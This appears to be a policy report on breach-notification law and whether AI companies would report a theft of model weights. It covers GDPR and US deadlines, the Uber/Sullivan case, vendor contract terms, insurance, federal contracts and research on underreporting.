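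The GDPR also covers far more data than California's list. It applies to any information about an identifiable person, which includes email addresses and most chatbot conversations, and unauthorised access counts as a breach even if the intruder copied nothing. A theft of weights might also count. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because someone may be able to extract the data from it. A company that has lost only its weights could therefore have to report within three days in Europe without having to notify anyone in California.

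In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the rule. The proposal would set a 96-hour deadline and focus on higher-risk incidents, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. It was still in committee, with amendments as recent as July 2026, according to the security company Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), welcomes the extra day but expects it to make very little difference, because first reports will lack detail anyway. The higher threshold would probably matter more, because companies first assess the risk themselves and more of them could conclude that they had nothing to report.

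### From stolen weights to a data breach

Suppose that on 1 March a company voluntarily tells the FBI that someone has copied its weights. The agents recognise the group responsible and mention that it usually takes customer records as well. The company's investigators search more widely, and on 10 March they find that the intruder also copied the names and passport numbers that users had supplied to prove their identity. If the company then uses all the time the law allows, the breach becomes known like this:

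| Latest date | Step | Who learns of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Voluntary report about the weights | FBI |
| 13 March | Report under the GDPR, if European users are affected | A European data regulator |
| 9 April | Notice to Californians | Users, and soon the press |
| 24 April | Copy of the notice to the attorney general | Anyone who checks the state's database |

Even these dates are open to argument. The company would say it discovered the data breach on 10 March, when it found that passport numbers were missing. A state attorney general might answer that the company should have suspected the loss from 1 March, and the report to the FBI would show that the company already knew about the intruder.

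Regulators that set no fixed reporting deadline may also act. The United States has no general federal breach-notification law, but the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including security that falls short of what a company promised its users. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can impose an order that commonly lasts 20 years, with penalties for breaking it. In 2023 it opened an investigation into OpenAI that included a leak of some users' data. State attorneys general also often act together. In 2018 Uber paid $148 million to settle with all fifty states and the District of Columbia over a breach it had hidden.

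The voluntary report is the least important part of this chain, and it makes a real difference mainly for a company that would otherwise have stopped looking. A company that finds an intruder near its weights has to search its other systems anyway, at least to make sure the intruder has gone, and it would probably find the missing passport numbers without the FBI. Even if the company reports nothing, California's 30-day deadline runs from "discovery or notification", so it also starts if a researcher tells the company that its users' data is for sale.

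### The advantage of not knowing

A company's duty to notify depends on what it knows or reasonably believes, so it has some reason to stop investigating. If its investigators establish only how the intruder reached the model weights, they may never learn that the intruder also took passport numbers. A company that has no record of which files left its network can also truthfully say that it has found no evidence that anyone took personal data.

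The law reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. A company that knows an intruder had access to its user database for a week would struggle to argue that it reasonably believed the data was safe. In Europe, regulators expect a company to investigate promptly once it has signs of a breach. The GDPR also requires it to keep an internal record of every personal-data breach, including those it doesn't have to report.

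Companies have some discretion over whether a breach requires notice, and the people who decide work for the company that would have to pay. Many states let a company skip the notice if it concludes that the breach is unlikely to harm anyone. California has no such exception, but a company there can still decide that a file falls outside the law's definition of personal information, or that an intruder viewed the data without acquiring it.

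There is little direct evidence that companies cut investigations short for this reason, partly because a search that never happened leaves no record. Schwarcz and colleagues found in interviews that lawyers restrict what investigators write down, but mainly because of the risk of lawsuits, and the investigators had still done the work. There is better evidence of creative classification, but it comes from one extreme case. Uber treated its 2016 hack as legitimate research under its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find security flaws.

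### Why it can pay to call the police early

Notification laws also give companies a reason to contact law enforcement. In California, a company can delay telling users if a law-enforcement agency determines that the notice would impede a criminal investigation, and nearly all other states have a similar rule. The agency has to know about the breach to make that determination, so a company that calls the FBI on the first day has a better chance of getting a delay than one that calls on day 29.

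The law enforcement agency decides whether the company may delay notifying users, and the company must notify them promptly once the agency no longer objects. The company must also state in the notice whether an investigation delayed it, if it can determine that, so users will eventually learn that the police were involved. A police investigation doesn't pause the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator.

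Florida goes further than California. A company that thinks harm is unlikely can skip the notice there only after investigating and consulting law enforcement, and it must send the state its written conclusion within 30 days. To skip the notice, the company therefore has to tell the government about the breach.

Cooperation may also reduce a penalty. *Cal. Civ. Code § 1798.199.90* lets a court consider a company's good-faith cooperation when setting the amount under the privacy act. But a reduction isn't guaranteed, and it would come after the state had already decided to sue.

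### The prosecution of Joseph Sullivan

Uber hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as its chief security officer in 2015, when the FTC was already investigating an earlier breach. In that breach, a hacker found a key to Uber's Amazon storage in publicly visible code and used it to download data on tens of thousands of drivers. Sullivan presented Uber's security programme to the FTC in March 2016 and testified under oath that November.

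Ten days after testifying, Sullivan learned that hackers had exploited the same weakness again, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation*. He told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out". His team tracked down the hackers, and Uber paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which falsely stated that they had taken no data. According to Judge McKeown (2025) in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*, Sullivan then approved new statements telling the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the hackers had just downloaded unencrypted files. In 2017 he told Uber's new chief executive that the hackers had downloaded nothing. The chief executive discovered the truth, fired him and disclosed the breach. The FTC then withdrew from a settlement it had already accepted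 and wrote a new one with more reporting obligations.

Prosecutors say Sullivan kept the breach from all the Uber lawyers dealing with the FTC. But his lawyers, Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello (2026), say in *Reply Brief for Petitioner* that 31 other people at Uber knew about it, including the chief executive at the time and the in-house lawyer responsible for the FTC investigation. They also quote the trial judge as saying that the non-disclosure agreement "wasn't an act of a coverup" but part of solving the problem.

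The jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstruction and of misprision, which means concealing someone else's felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, according to KTVU's *Former Uber exec sentenced for covering up data breach* (2023). The judge instead gave him three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. The Ninth Circuit upheld both convictions in March 2025, then amended its opinion and refused to rehear the case that November. The Supreme Court declined on 29 June 2026 to hear Sullivan's appeal, according to its *Order List* (2026).

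### What the ruling makes criminal

The ruling doesn't make it a crime to keep a breach secret. Obstruction requires a proceeding before a federal agency, a defendant who knows about it, and a deliberate, corrupt attempt to influence or impede it. A company that no federal agency is investigating can't commit this offence by staying silent. The FTC was investigating Uber, and nobody disputed that Uber had a duty to tell it about the new breach. Causing Uber to withhold that information was enough to convict Sullivan, so McKeown left open whether an employee with no such duty commits obstruction just by withholding information.

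Sullivan's lawyers also argued that the jury should have had to find a link between his conduct and the FTC's investigation. Swaminathan and colleagues report that the government conceded the law requires this link, and that appeals courts are split two to two on the question. The Ninth Circuit held that the standard jury instructions already implied the requirement. Because the Supreme Court didn't take the case, a security executive in California may have slightly less protection than one in New York.

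Misprision doesn't depend on an investigation, so it could apply to more companies. The hackers' crime was accessing Uber's computers without authorisation and taking information. Sullivan argued that the non-disclosure agreement had retroactively authorised their access. The court rejected this because the hackers needed permission when they got in. It didn't decide whether a bug-bounty programme could give researchers permission in advance.

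The statute defines misprision as concealing a felony "and" failing to report it, although McKeown summarises it with "or". Earlier Ninth Circuit decisions require an active step to hide the crime. An AI company that discovers a theft of its weights and tells nobody therefore doesn't commit misprision. Paying the thief to sign a false account of the theft probably would count as an active step. Promptly and truthfully reporting the theft to the FBI avoids the problem, because the statute requires only telling someone in authority about the felony.

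The case also shows how security chiefs' interests can differ from their employers'. Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023) calls it probably the first criminal case against a security executive for mishandling a breach, and says that it divided the profession. A security chief who could personally face prosecution has a reason to report a breach, or at least to make the general counsel decide in writing, even when silence would cost the company less.

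But misprision also requires full knowledge that someone has committed a felony, including that the offence carries more than a year in prison. The court could easily infer that Sullivan knew this, because he had once helped to prosecute a hacker. It would be much harder to convict an executive who had no legal training and whose investigators stopped before they could tell whether the intruder had copied anything.

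## Customer confidence and contract terms with partners

Notification laws don't cover stolen model weights, but a contract could. For example, a bank that uses an AI model for customer service could require the developer to tell it about any serious intrusion. The standard terms that AI companies publish require notice only when an intruder reaches customers' personal data, and they limit what the company may tell outsiders, including the government.

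### What AI companies promise their customers

Most businesses accept a developer's standard terms. The largest negotiate their own, which neither side usually publishes.

Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) requires the company to tell a customer in writing within 48 hours of becoming aware of a "security breach". The term covers only failures of Anthropic's security that expose, alter or destroy personal data the customer submitted. OpenAI (2025) uses almost the same definition in its addendum, which also covers breaches at the companies that handle data for it. OpenAI promises notice "without undue delay" but sets no limit in hours.

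Neither definition covers the theft of model weights or of a customer's business secrets that contain no personal data, such as a drug company's unpublished formula. OpenAI has a response plan for any event that compromises its services, according to a 2024 description of its security measures, but it promises to tell customers only about personal-data breaches.

Customers might want to know if a model's weights are stolen. A thief can study a private copy to find ways around the model's safeguards, then use them against the version that customers rely on. A stolen general model shouldn't contain business customers' data, because Anthropic's terms forbid training on that data and OpenAI's require the customer's explicit agreement. But a stolen model that a customer has adapted with its own documents could reveal some of their contents.

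Other industry contracts are broader. Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* covers all customer data on systems that Google controls. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) require suppliers to report even suspected incidents, which is more than OpenAI promises its own customers.

| Who must give notice | Data covered | Deadline | Right to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to customers | Personal data | 48 hours | Customer may audit, and doesn't pay Anthropic's costs if the audit follows a breach |
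| OpenAI, to customers | Personal data | Without undue delay | One audit a year where privacy law requires it, at the customer's expense |
| Google, to cloud customers | All customer data | Promptly and without undue delay | Customer may audit where privacy law requires it, and Google may charge |
| Suppliers, to OpenAI | All OpenAI data | 48 hours, even if only suspected | OpenAI may review records and premises |

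Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts limit how much a customer can recover by suing over a breach. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. They also require arbitration and rule out class actions. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has a similar limit, but a customer can recover lost profits up to that limit if OpenAI failed to follow its own security measures. OpenAI's limit doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A customer could argue that deliberately hiding a breach is wilful misconduct, so concealment may expose OpenAI to larger claims than the breach itself.

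PitchBook (2026) reports that in June Anthropic had more than 1,000 customers each worth over $1 million a year. If 1,000 customers had each paid $1 million and proved losses up to the limit, Anthropic would owe them $1 billion, about 0.07 per cent of its value when it listed. Most customers would struggle to prove losses close to the limit.

Losing the customers could cost more. Under Anthropic's standard terms, customers can leave at any time. OpenAI's customers normally have to wait until their contract ends, unless OpenAI seriously breaches the contract and fails to remedy the breach within 30 days. A customer that leaves for that reason doesn't have to pay the rest of its minimum. A company could fix the flaw that let a thief in, but it isn't obvious how it would remedy the theft of data.

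### Handing a customer's information to the FBI

Suppose an attacker takes over a customer's account and uses it to get further into an AI company's systems. The FBI would want to see the account's activity and perhaps what the attacker typed. Under Anthropic's terms, everything submitted through the account is the customer's confidential information. Anthropic may share it with staff and advisers who need it, or when a law or order requires disclosure. The terms contain no exception for a voluntary report to government.

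The general confidentiality clause in OpenAI's agreement has the same gap. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), forbids customers to disclose its confidential information and lists no exception, even for disclosure that the law requires, although a contract can't override a subpoena. If AWS engineers explained in confidence how an intruder had moved through its systems, an AI company that passed this to the FBI would break the clause as written.

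Lawyers can write an exception for voluntary reports into a contract. OpenAI's agreement, for example, lets it share information about a customer's abusive content after it suspends or drops that customer, where sharing is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. This exception fits cases where an attacker poses as a customer better than cases where an attacker takes over an honest customer's account.

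A company can avoid most of the problem by leaving its partners' information out of the report. The time of the intrusion, the internet addresses involved and the names of the copied files are usually its own information. If the FBI needs a customer's data, it can obtain a subpoena or court order that requires the company to disclose it. But Anthropic must normally tell the customer promptly about such a demand, and OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to do so before disclosing the data. The customer may then learn of the breach, unless the law or a court forbids the notice. If the company invited the subpoena, the disclosure also might not count as compelled. The court in *Pacific Pictures* treated disclosure under an invited subpoena as voluntary, though it was deciding a question of privilege, not contract.

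The legal risk from these clauses is probably small. A customer would have to show that it lost money because the FBI saw its data, and courts are reluctant to enforce secrecy agreements that would conceal a crime. The commercial risk is larger for a company that markets itself on privacy, especially to foreign customers who don't want the American government to have their data. The clauses also delay reporting, because lawyers have to check which contracts apply before the security team can send anything.

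### When one incident means a thousand notices

Anthropic's 48 hours to notify customers start when it becomes aware of a breach, so it matters when staff formally record one. Security teams commonly log an unexplained alert as an "event" and upgrade it as they learn more. If a company using the same terms tells the FBI on Monday morning that an intruder has copied customers' personal data, it must notify every affected customer by Wednesday morning. The FBI report would make it hard to claim later that the company became aware only on Thursday.

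Customers may have to notify others. Google requires customers that handle data on someone else's behalf to forward Google's incident notices promptly. A company selling software built on an AI model may owe its own clients a similar warning, and clients in Europe would then have to consider reporting to a data regulator. OpenAI's *Ad Tools DPA* requires OpenAI and its advertisers each to tell the other about personal-data incidents likely to affect the other's legal duties.

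The more customers a company tells about a breach, the more likely the news is to leak. If each customer independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one of *n* customers does so is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is 39 per cent for 100 customers and over 99 per cent for 1,000. In its *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, Anthropic accepts that public schools may have to release its confidential information under public-records laws, though a school must warn Anthropic first. A journalist could therefore obtain a breach notice by requesting it from a school district.

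Anthropic and Google both state that giving notice of a breach is not an admission of fault. That may help them in a later dispute, but customers can still ask hard questions.

This chain of notices gives a company a reason to avoid recording a breach of customer data, or to record it late. It is a much weaker reason to hide a theft of model weights, because under the published terms a company can report the theft to the FBI without having to notify its customers. Negotiated contracts may differ. EU rules for the financial sector, for example, require certain contracts to make technology suppliers give notice of any development that might seriously affect the service. If a theft made the developer withdraw a model that a European bank relied on, the bank would probably be entitled to notice.

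### Cloud and computing suppliers

AI companies keep much of their work on other companies' computers. If hackers stole model weights by breaking Google's security, Google would have to tell the AI company, because its definition of a breach isn't limited to personal data. But if the hackers used a password stolen from one of the AI company's engineers, the failure would be the AI company's. AWS makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, unless AWS caused it by breaking the agreement. Even then, its standard terms exclude liability for the value of what customers store, so a company that lost weights worth billions couldn't recover that value from AWS.

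A company might also worry about how its cloud provider would react. AWS can suspend all or part of a customer's service immediately on notice if the customer's use poses a security risk, and the customer still owes any fees incurred during the suspension. An account under an intruder's control could pose such a risk. But AWS would lose revenue by suspending a large customer, so it would be more likely to isolate the affected machines.

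Cloud providers won't necessarily report a theft on the AI company's behalf. AWS promises not to give customers' content to any government unless the law or a binding order requires it. The promise doesn't clearly cover facts that AWS observes about an attack, such as the addresses it came from. Google's terms for government buyers require customers to tell Google promptly about any unauthorised access to its services.

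Some companies that supply computing power also develop their own AI models, so an AI company that tells one of them about stolen weights is revealing a weakness to a competitor. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). In a filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX describes training its own model, Grok 5, at one of the two data centres that Anthropic uses. Google and Amazon also rent out computers and develop models.

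If SpaceX canceled its contract with Anthropic, it would give up about $15 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* compares that amount with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025. SpaceX would therefore cancel over a breach at Anthropic only if the breach were very serious or SpaceX already wanted a pretext to leave.

Outsiders know the contract's price and notice period because SpaceX was preparing to list its shares. A listed company has to file an ordinary business contract only if it depends substantially on that contract, and SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing this one. Companies that do file contracts can often black out sensitive terms. It is therefore hard to tell whether the biggest computing deals require either side to disclose a breach, or let a supplier end the deal because of one.

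### Suppliers and outside evaluators

A supplier may discover a breach that affects an AI company before the company does. OpenAI's terms require the supplier to tell OpenAI within 48 hours and to hand over logs on request. If the supplier caused the incident by ignoring the required security measures, it must also repay certain costs, including legally required notices and credit monitoring. OpenAI alone decides the timing, content and manner of the notices covered by that clause, which are mainly notices to the people affected. The clause doesn't expressly stop a supplier from calling the FBI, but a small supplier would be unlikely to do so without first asking its most valuable client.

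Firms that test models before release, such as Irregular, may hold login keys and detailed notes on a model's weaknesses. Their contracts are mostly private. If they resemble OpenAI's supplier terms, an evaluator that found an intruder would have to tell the AI company within two days but might have no clear right to tell the government. The AI company may also lack a clear right to tell the government, because an evaluator's unpublished tests and attack methods are trade secrets too.

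### Conditions set by insurers

Many cyber-insurance policies set conditions besides prompt notice. Under these policies, the company must get the insurer's consent before hiring lawyers or investigators, or choose them from an approved list, and it can't admit liability without consent. If it hires a forensic firm without meeting these conditions, it may have to pay the bill itself.

None of these conditions forbids a report to the FBI, and some policies require one before the insurer will reimburse a ransom. But if a company writes in its report that a server was unpatched, that could look like an admission of liability, so its lawyers may want the insurer to see the draft. Lawyers approved by the insurer also tend to be cautious in the ways Schwarcz and colleagues described.

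An honest account of a breach can also show that the company described its security incorrectly when it applied for insurance. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had said it required a second form of identification at login, but Travelers alleged that it used one only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A report to government adds little to this risk, because the insurer will demand its own account before paying.

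Identifying the attacker may also affect a company's insurance cover. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function or defend itself. A theft of model weights that caused no wider disruption probably wouldn't fall under that exclusion, but some policies have wider ones, and an insurer could cite an FBI conclusion that a foreign government was responsible to refuse a claim.

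Insurance is unlikely to determine whether a company reports the theft of its model weights, because policies typically pay for investigators, lawyers and notices but not for the value of the company's own stolen trade secrets.

### Government customers

Federal contracts can require companies to report breaches. The Defense Department requires contractors that hold certain sensitive but unclassified information to report a cyber incident affecting that information, or the systems that store it, within 72 hours of discovery. They must also keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days in case the department wants to examine them. These requirements don't apply to contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products.

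An AI company could therefore sell to the Pentagon and still have no contractual duty to report stolen weights if it stored them on a separate commercial network. The clause would be more likely to cover a model adapted with sensitive defence information.

Other agencies may soon impose a similar rule. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) describes a proposal covering "controlled unclassified information", which includes social security numbers and details of weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Contractors would have to report unauthorised access within 72 hours of discovery and meet the federal security standard SP 800-171. Procurement lawyers told Starks in October 2026 that the rule could arrive by the end of the year, and probably no later than the end of President Trump's term.

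An earlier draft gave contractors only eight hours and also covered suspected incidents. Industry groups still object to the longer deadline, and the Aerospace Industries Association wants 30 days. Contractors also complain that agencies don't always mark the information clearly, so a company may not know whether an intruder has accessed any of it. The Chamber of Commerce points out that reports would go to separate contacts at each agency. An AI company with several federal customers might have to report the same breach several times, and no single office would necessarily have all the details.

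Agencies can also learn of a breach as customers. Federal buyers who purchase through the reseller Carahsoft get a version of Anthropic's commercial terms with the data processing addendum attached, so they can expect notice if an intruder reaches their personal data.

The False Claims Act makes these reports riskier for a company whose security was worse than it claimed. It lets the government recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim, from anyone who knowingly or recklessly bills it on false pretences. Starks reports that since 2022 the government has increasingly used the act against contractors with poor security. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a case brought by its former cybersecurity chief, who received $2.61 million.

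A contractor can face such a claim without having suffered a breach. In 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million over alleged security flaws in systems it had sold to federal agencies. The government argued that Illumina's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken in. The defence contractor MORSECORP paid $4.6 million the same year. It had given itself a security score of 104 out of 110 and left that score in place after a consultant put the true figure at minus 142.

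Suppose an agency paid an AI company $20 million because of a false statement about security. If a court counted the full payment as the government's loss, the company would owe three times that amount, or $60 million, plus penalties. It could argue for much less because the agency received a working product. If the company reported the false statement within 30 days of learning the facts, before it knew of any case or investigation, and cooperated fully, the court could reduce the damages to twice the loss, or $40 million.

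Reporting a breach is much less risky for a company that has described its security accurately. Defence procurement rules state that a reported incident is not, by itself, evidence of inadequate security. If a company has misrepresented its security, the report may prompt an examination that exposes the false statement, but missing the 72-hour reporting deadline would break the contract and could support a second claim.

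### Whether customers leave

Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites a survey of 820 decision makers in which 53 per cent named privacy and security as a main difficulty in adopting generative AI. The survey doesn't measure how many would leave a supplier after a breach.

Evidence from other industries suggests that most customers stay after a breach. In a survey that the RAND Corporation published in 2016, 11 per cent of Americans who had received a breach notice said they had stopped dealing with the company. The British telecoms company TalkTalk attributed the loss of 95,000 of its four million customers, about 2.4 per cent, to a widely publicised hack in 2015.

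Customers who stay may still spend less. Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018) compared a retailer's customers whose details hackers had stolen with others whose details were safe. After the breach was announced, the affected customers cut their spending by about a third relative to the others. Some moved to sales channels of the retailer that the hackers hadn't reached. The retailer's most loyal customers reacted least.

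These were consumers who had lost personal data. Businesses that buy AI may behave differently, because their lawyers and security teams can force a change of supplier, and some businesses can switch AI models fairly easily. OpenAI removed one of its own suppliers, Mixpanel, from its services and ended the relationship after Mixpanel's 2025 breach.

Fewer customers would have a reason to leave a company that lost only its model weights because, unlike Mixpanel, it wouldn't have lost customer data. If 5 per cent of Anthropic's 1,000 largest customers left anyway, Anthropic would lose at least $50 million a year in revenue. A confidential report to the FBI would lead to that loss only if the customers found out.

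## How much goes unreported: the evidence

Underreporting is the gap between the breaches companies know about and those they disclose to anyone outside. Nobody can count unreported breaches directly, so researchers estimate the gap by comparing a partial record with a fuller one, such as police reports with a criminal gang's own list of victims. The estimate depends on how complete the fuller record is, and every such record omits some breaches.

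Some breaches go unreported because the company never notices them. Suppose intruders break into 100 companies, 50 of the companies find out, and 10 of those tell the government. Of the 90 that didn't report, 40 knew about the breach and 50 did not. Many published figures don't separate these groups, and some count a breach as unreported even when the company told the government confidentially, because the public never learned of it.

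### Two British counts of serious attacks

The UK's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations require hospitals, water companies, transport operators and other essential services to report any incident that significantly disrupts their service. Each organisation reports to the authority for its sector, which passes the information to GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. Because GCHQ is exempt from freedom-of-information law, Ali and Hicks sent 22 information requests to the sector authorities and other public bodies for *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026). They counted 103 reports for 2024, of which 30 concerned cybersecurity. None of the 103 came from the energy sector.

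The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps victims of attacks, classed 89 of the incidents it handled in its 2024 reporting year as significant or highly significant. Thirty is about a third of 89, so Ali and Hicks suggest the regulations may miss around two thirds of serious incidents. The NCSC funded their research.

The NCSC's count of 89 incidents covers September 2023 to August 2024, while the 30 reports cover calendar year 2024. The NCSC counted 204 incidents in its following reporting year. If each reporting year's incidents were spread evenly over its months, calendar year 2024 would have had about 127, and the 30 reports would equal less than a quarter of that number.

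The counts also differ in scope. The NCSC helps government departments and large companies that the regulations don't cover, which makes the gap look wider than it is. But the regulators count one report for every organisation affected, so their total overstates the number of separate incidents. Five of the seven cybersecurity reports from Scottish health boards concerned a single breach at a supplier, SMS-Teknik, so the 30 reports describe at most 26 separate incidents. Northern Ireland contributed eight reports, and officials there said none involved a direct attack on the affected organisation.

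Some organisations report late. Ali and Hicks cite an earlier Scottish government release covering 20 reports from 2024, of which 11 arrived more than 72 hours after the incident.

A more basic limitation is that the comparison can't show how many companies told nobody, because the NCSC knew about all 89 incidents. Some victims presumably called it voluntarily, and it can learn of other attacks from its own sources. A company that phoned the NCSC on the first day but filed no report with its regulator would count towards the gap, even though it had told the government. The figures do show how little a compulsory scheme picks up.

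A company can also obey the regulations and report nothing, because the duty to report depends mainly on how much an incident disrupts services. In English healthcare, for example, an incident must be reported if it causes any additional casualties or puts more than 50 patients at risk of clinical harm. A hospital that lost research data but kept treating patients normally might not have to report it. In November 2025 the British government introduced a bill that would widen the definition of a reportable incident to include events capable of causing harm, and would require each notification to go to GCHQ at the same time as the regulator.

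### Where the 3 per cent comes from

Ali and Hicks also cite an estimate that only about 3 per cent of cyber incidents become public. It comes from two American data sets, one covering more than 30,000 cyber-insurance policies and the claims made on them, and another covering more than 100,000 incidents that became public over several decades, gathered from news sites, SEC filings and similar sources.

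The method relies on the fact that a company can keep a breach out of the press and still claim on its insurance. Claims should therefore give a better idea of how often companies of a particular size suffer an incident. Dividing that rate by the rate in the public data gives a correction factor:

correction factor = rate of insurance claims ÷ rate of publicly known incidents, for companies with the same revenue

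If the factor is five, each public incident stands for five real ones. Multiplying the number of public incidents at each revenue level by the factor for that level, and adding the results, gives an estimate of the true total. Public incidents made up about 3 per cent of that estimate.

Small businesses dominate that average. The factor was around 100 for the smallest companies and close to one for the largest. For example, if small companies had 1,000 incidents, of which 10 became public, and large companies had 20, all of which became public, the public record would contain 30 of 1,020 incidents, or 2.9 per cent. The 3 per cent figure therefore should not be read as the chance that a large company will disclose a breach.

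The estimate is also rough. Companies that buy cyber insurance may differ from those that don't. The list of businesses used for the public data contained far more very small companies than the US census does, which probably exaggerates underreporting among companies with revenue below about $1 million. Most American companies are that small. The published formulas, however, may understate underreporting. They divide claims by years of insurance cover but divide public incidents, which span decades, only by the number of companies. If the calculation followed them, it compared decades of public incidents with a single year of claims, and the true public share is lower than 3 per cent.

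Neither data set includes breaches that the company didn't notice or didn't file an insurance claim for. This matters for stolen secrets because cyber policies typically don't pay for their value. The estimate also concerns disclosure to the public, so a company that told its insurer and the FBI but kept the breach out of the press would count as hiding it.

### The Hive gang's own records

The best direct evidence on reporting to government comes from criminals' records. Hive was a ransomware group that locked victims' files and demanded payment for the key. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) says Hive targeted more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries. From July 2022 to January 2023, FBI agents had secret access to the control panel Hive used to run its attacks, so they could see whom the group was attacking whether or not the victim had reported it.

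The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said at the press conference announcing the operation that only about 20 per cent of Hive's victims had reported potential issues to law enforcement during those months (Rev, *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript*, 2023). These organisations knew that something was wrong, because ransomware attackers demand payment from their victims. Undetected attacks, which distort most other measures, therefore hardly affect this one.

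The victims who stayed silent also had more to gain from calling the FBI than they could have known, because it was secretly copying Hive's decryption keys and giving them away. The FBI offered keys to more than 1,300 victims and estimated that this prevented at least $130 million in ransom payments, or about $100,000 per victim. One food company avoided paying a $10 million ransom demand.

Wray gave the 20 per cent figure in a speech and didn't explain how the FBI had calculated it. He didn't say whether it included victims abroad who had gone to their own police, and the FBI might not have heard about all of them. Agents also contacted victims themselves, in at least one case before the attackers had locked any files, and those victims had no need to report. Uncounted reports abroad and contact initiated by the FBI would both make the figure too low.

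Most of Hive's victims were American schools, hospitals and other critical infrastructure organisations, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023). They weren't typical companies. A school district has no share price to protect, though it may worry about parents and lawsuits. It is also unclear how the reporting rate would differ for other gangs' victims, since the FBI has seldom published a comparable figure.

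### Asking companies whether they told anyone

Surveys reach companies that never appear in police records, but they depend on people's willingness to tell an interviewer about breaches they may have kept from the authorities. Governments commission the largest surveys. For the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, Ipsos questioned 2,112 British businesses between August and December 2025. Of these, 43 per cent had identified a breach or attack in the previous year, and 40 per cent of that group had told someone outside the business about the most disruptive one.

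Businesses that told an outsider rarely told the government. Among the 204 that had told someone other than an IT provider, 26 per cent had told a bank or card company, 9 per cent Action Fraud, the national fraud-reporting service, and 6 per cent the police. Fewer than 0.5 per cent had told the NCSC, down from 4 per cent a year earlier. Since 40 per cent of breached businesses had told an outsider, at most about one in forty went directly to the police. If no business told more than one of the public bodies on the list, 37 per cent of those that reported told a public body, or about 15 per cent of all businesses with a breach.

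Most of these incidents didn't deserve a police investigation. For 69 per cent of the organisations affected, the most disruptive attack was phishing, fraudulent messages meant to trick staff into giving away passwords or money. The median cost to a business was zero, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. The survey is so dominated by minor incidents that it is a poor guide to what a company does after losing something valuable.

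Statistics Canada's *Impact of cybercrime on Canadian businesses, 2023* (2024) excludes some trivial cases by counting only incidents that affected the business. It also leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees. Of the 12,462 companies sampled, 71 per cent responded. About 16 per cent of businesses suffered such an incident in 2023, and 13 per cent of those reported one to the police, up from 10 per cent in 2021. This is at least five times the British rate of reporting to the police, though much of the difference probably comes from what each survey counted as an incident.

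German surveys by Bitkom, an association of technology companies, have produced very different results. In one, only a fifth of companies that had suffered a cyber-attack turned to government agencies, according to Computer&AUTOMATION's *Investigation of cyber attacks*. Computer&AUTOMATION's *Industry in the crosshairs* reports that in another, of 503 managing directors and security managers in industry, only 2 per cent of companies had refrained from reporting incidents to government agencies, and 78 per cent had filed criminal charges.

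The two surveys of German companies can't both be accurate about how often they report attacks. Bitkom's surveys often cover physical theft as well as hacking, and companies may routinely file charges over stolen laptops, which could partly explain the higher reporting rate in the second survey. The respondents were also senior people describing their own conduct. When the British survey asked all businesses what they had done or would do after an attack, 49 per cent said they would inform a regulator where required, far more than the share that had told any single authority about a real attack.

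### The reasons companies give

In the same surveys, companies that had not gone to the authorities gave their reasons. The German column comes from Computer&AUTOMATION's *Reasons for not involving government agencies in cyber attacks*, which summarises an earlier Bitkom survey. A dash means the published summary gives no figure. Companies in Canada and Germany could choose more than one answer.

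| Reason for not reporting | UK, 2025 | Canada, 2023 | Germany, earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too minor | 72% | 35% | – |
| Dealt with internally | 3% | 55% | – |
| Dealt with by outside IT consultants | – | 31% | – |
| Didn't know whom to tell | 10% | – | – |
| Reporting would achieve nothing | 5% | – | About 25% |
| Too much effort or cost | – | – | 31% |
| Fear of negative consequences | – | – | About 33% |
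| Damage to the company's image | – | – | About 25% |

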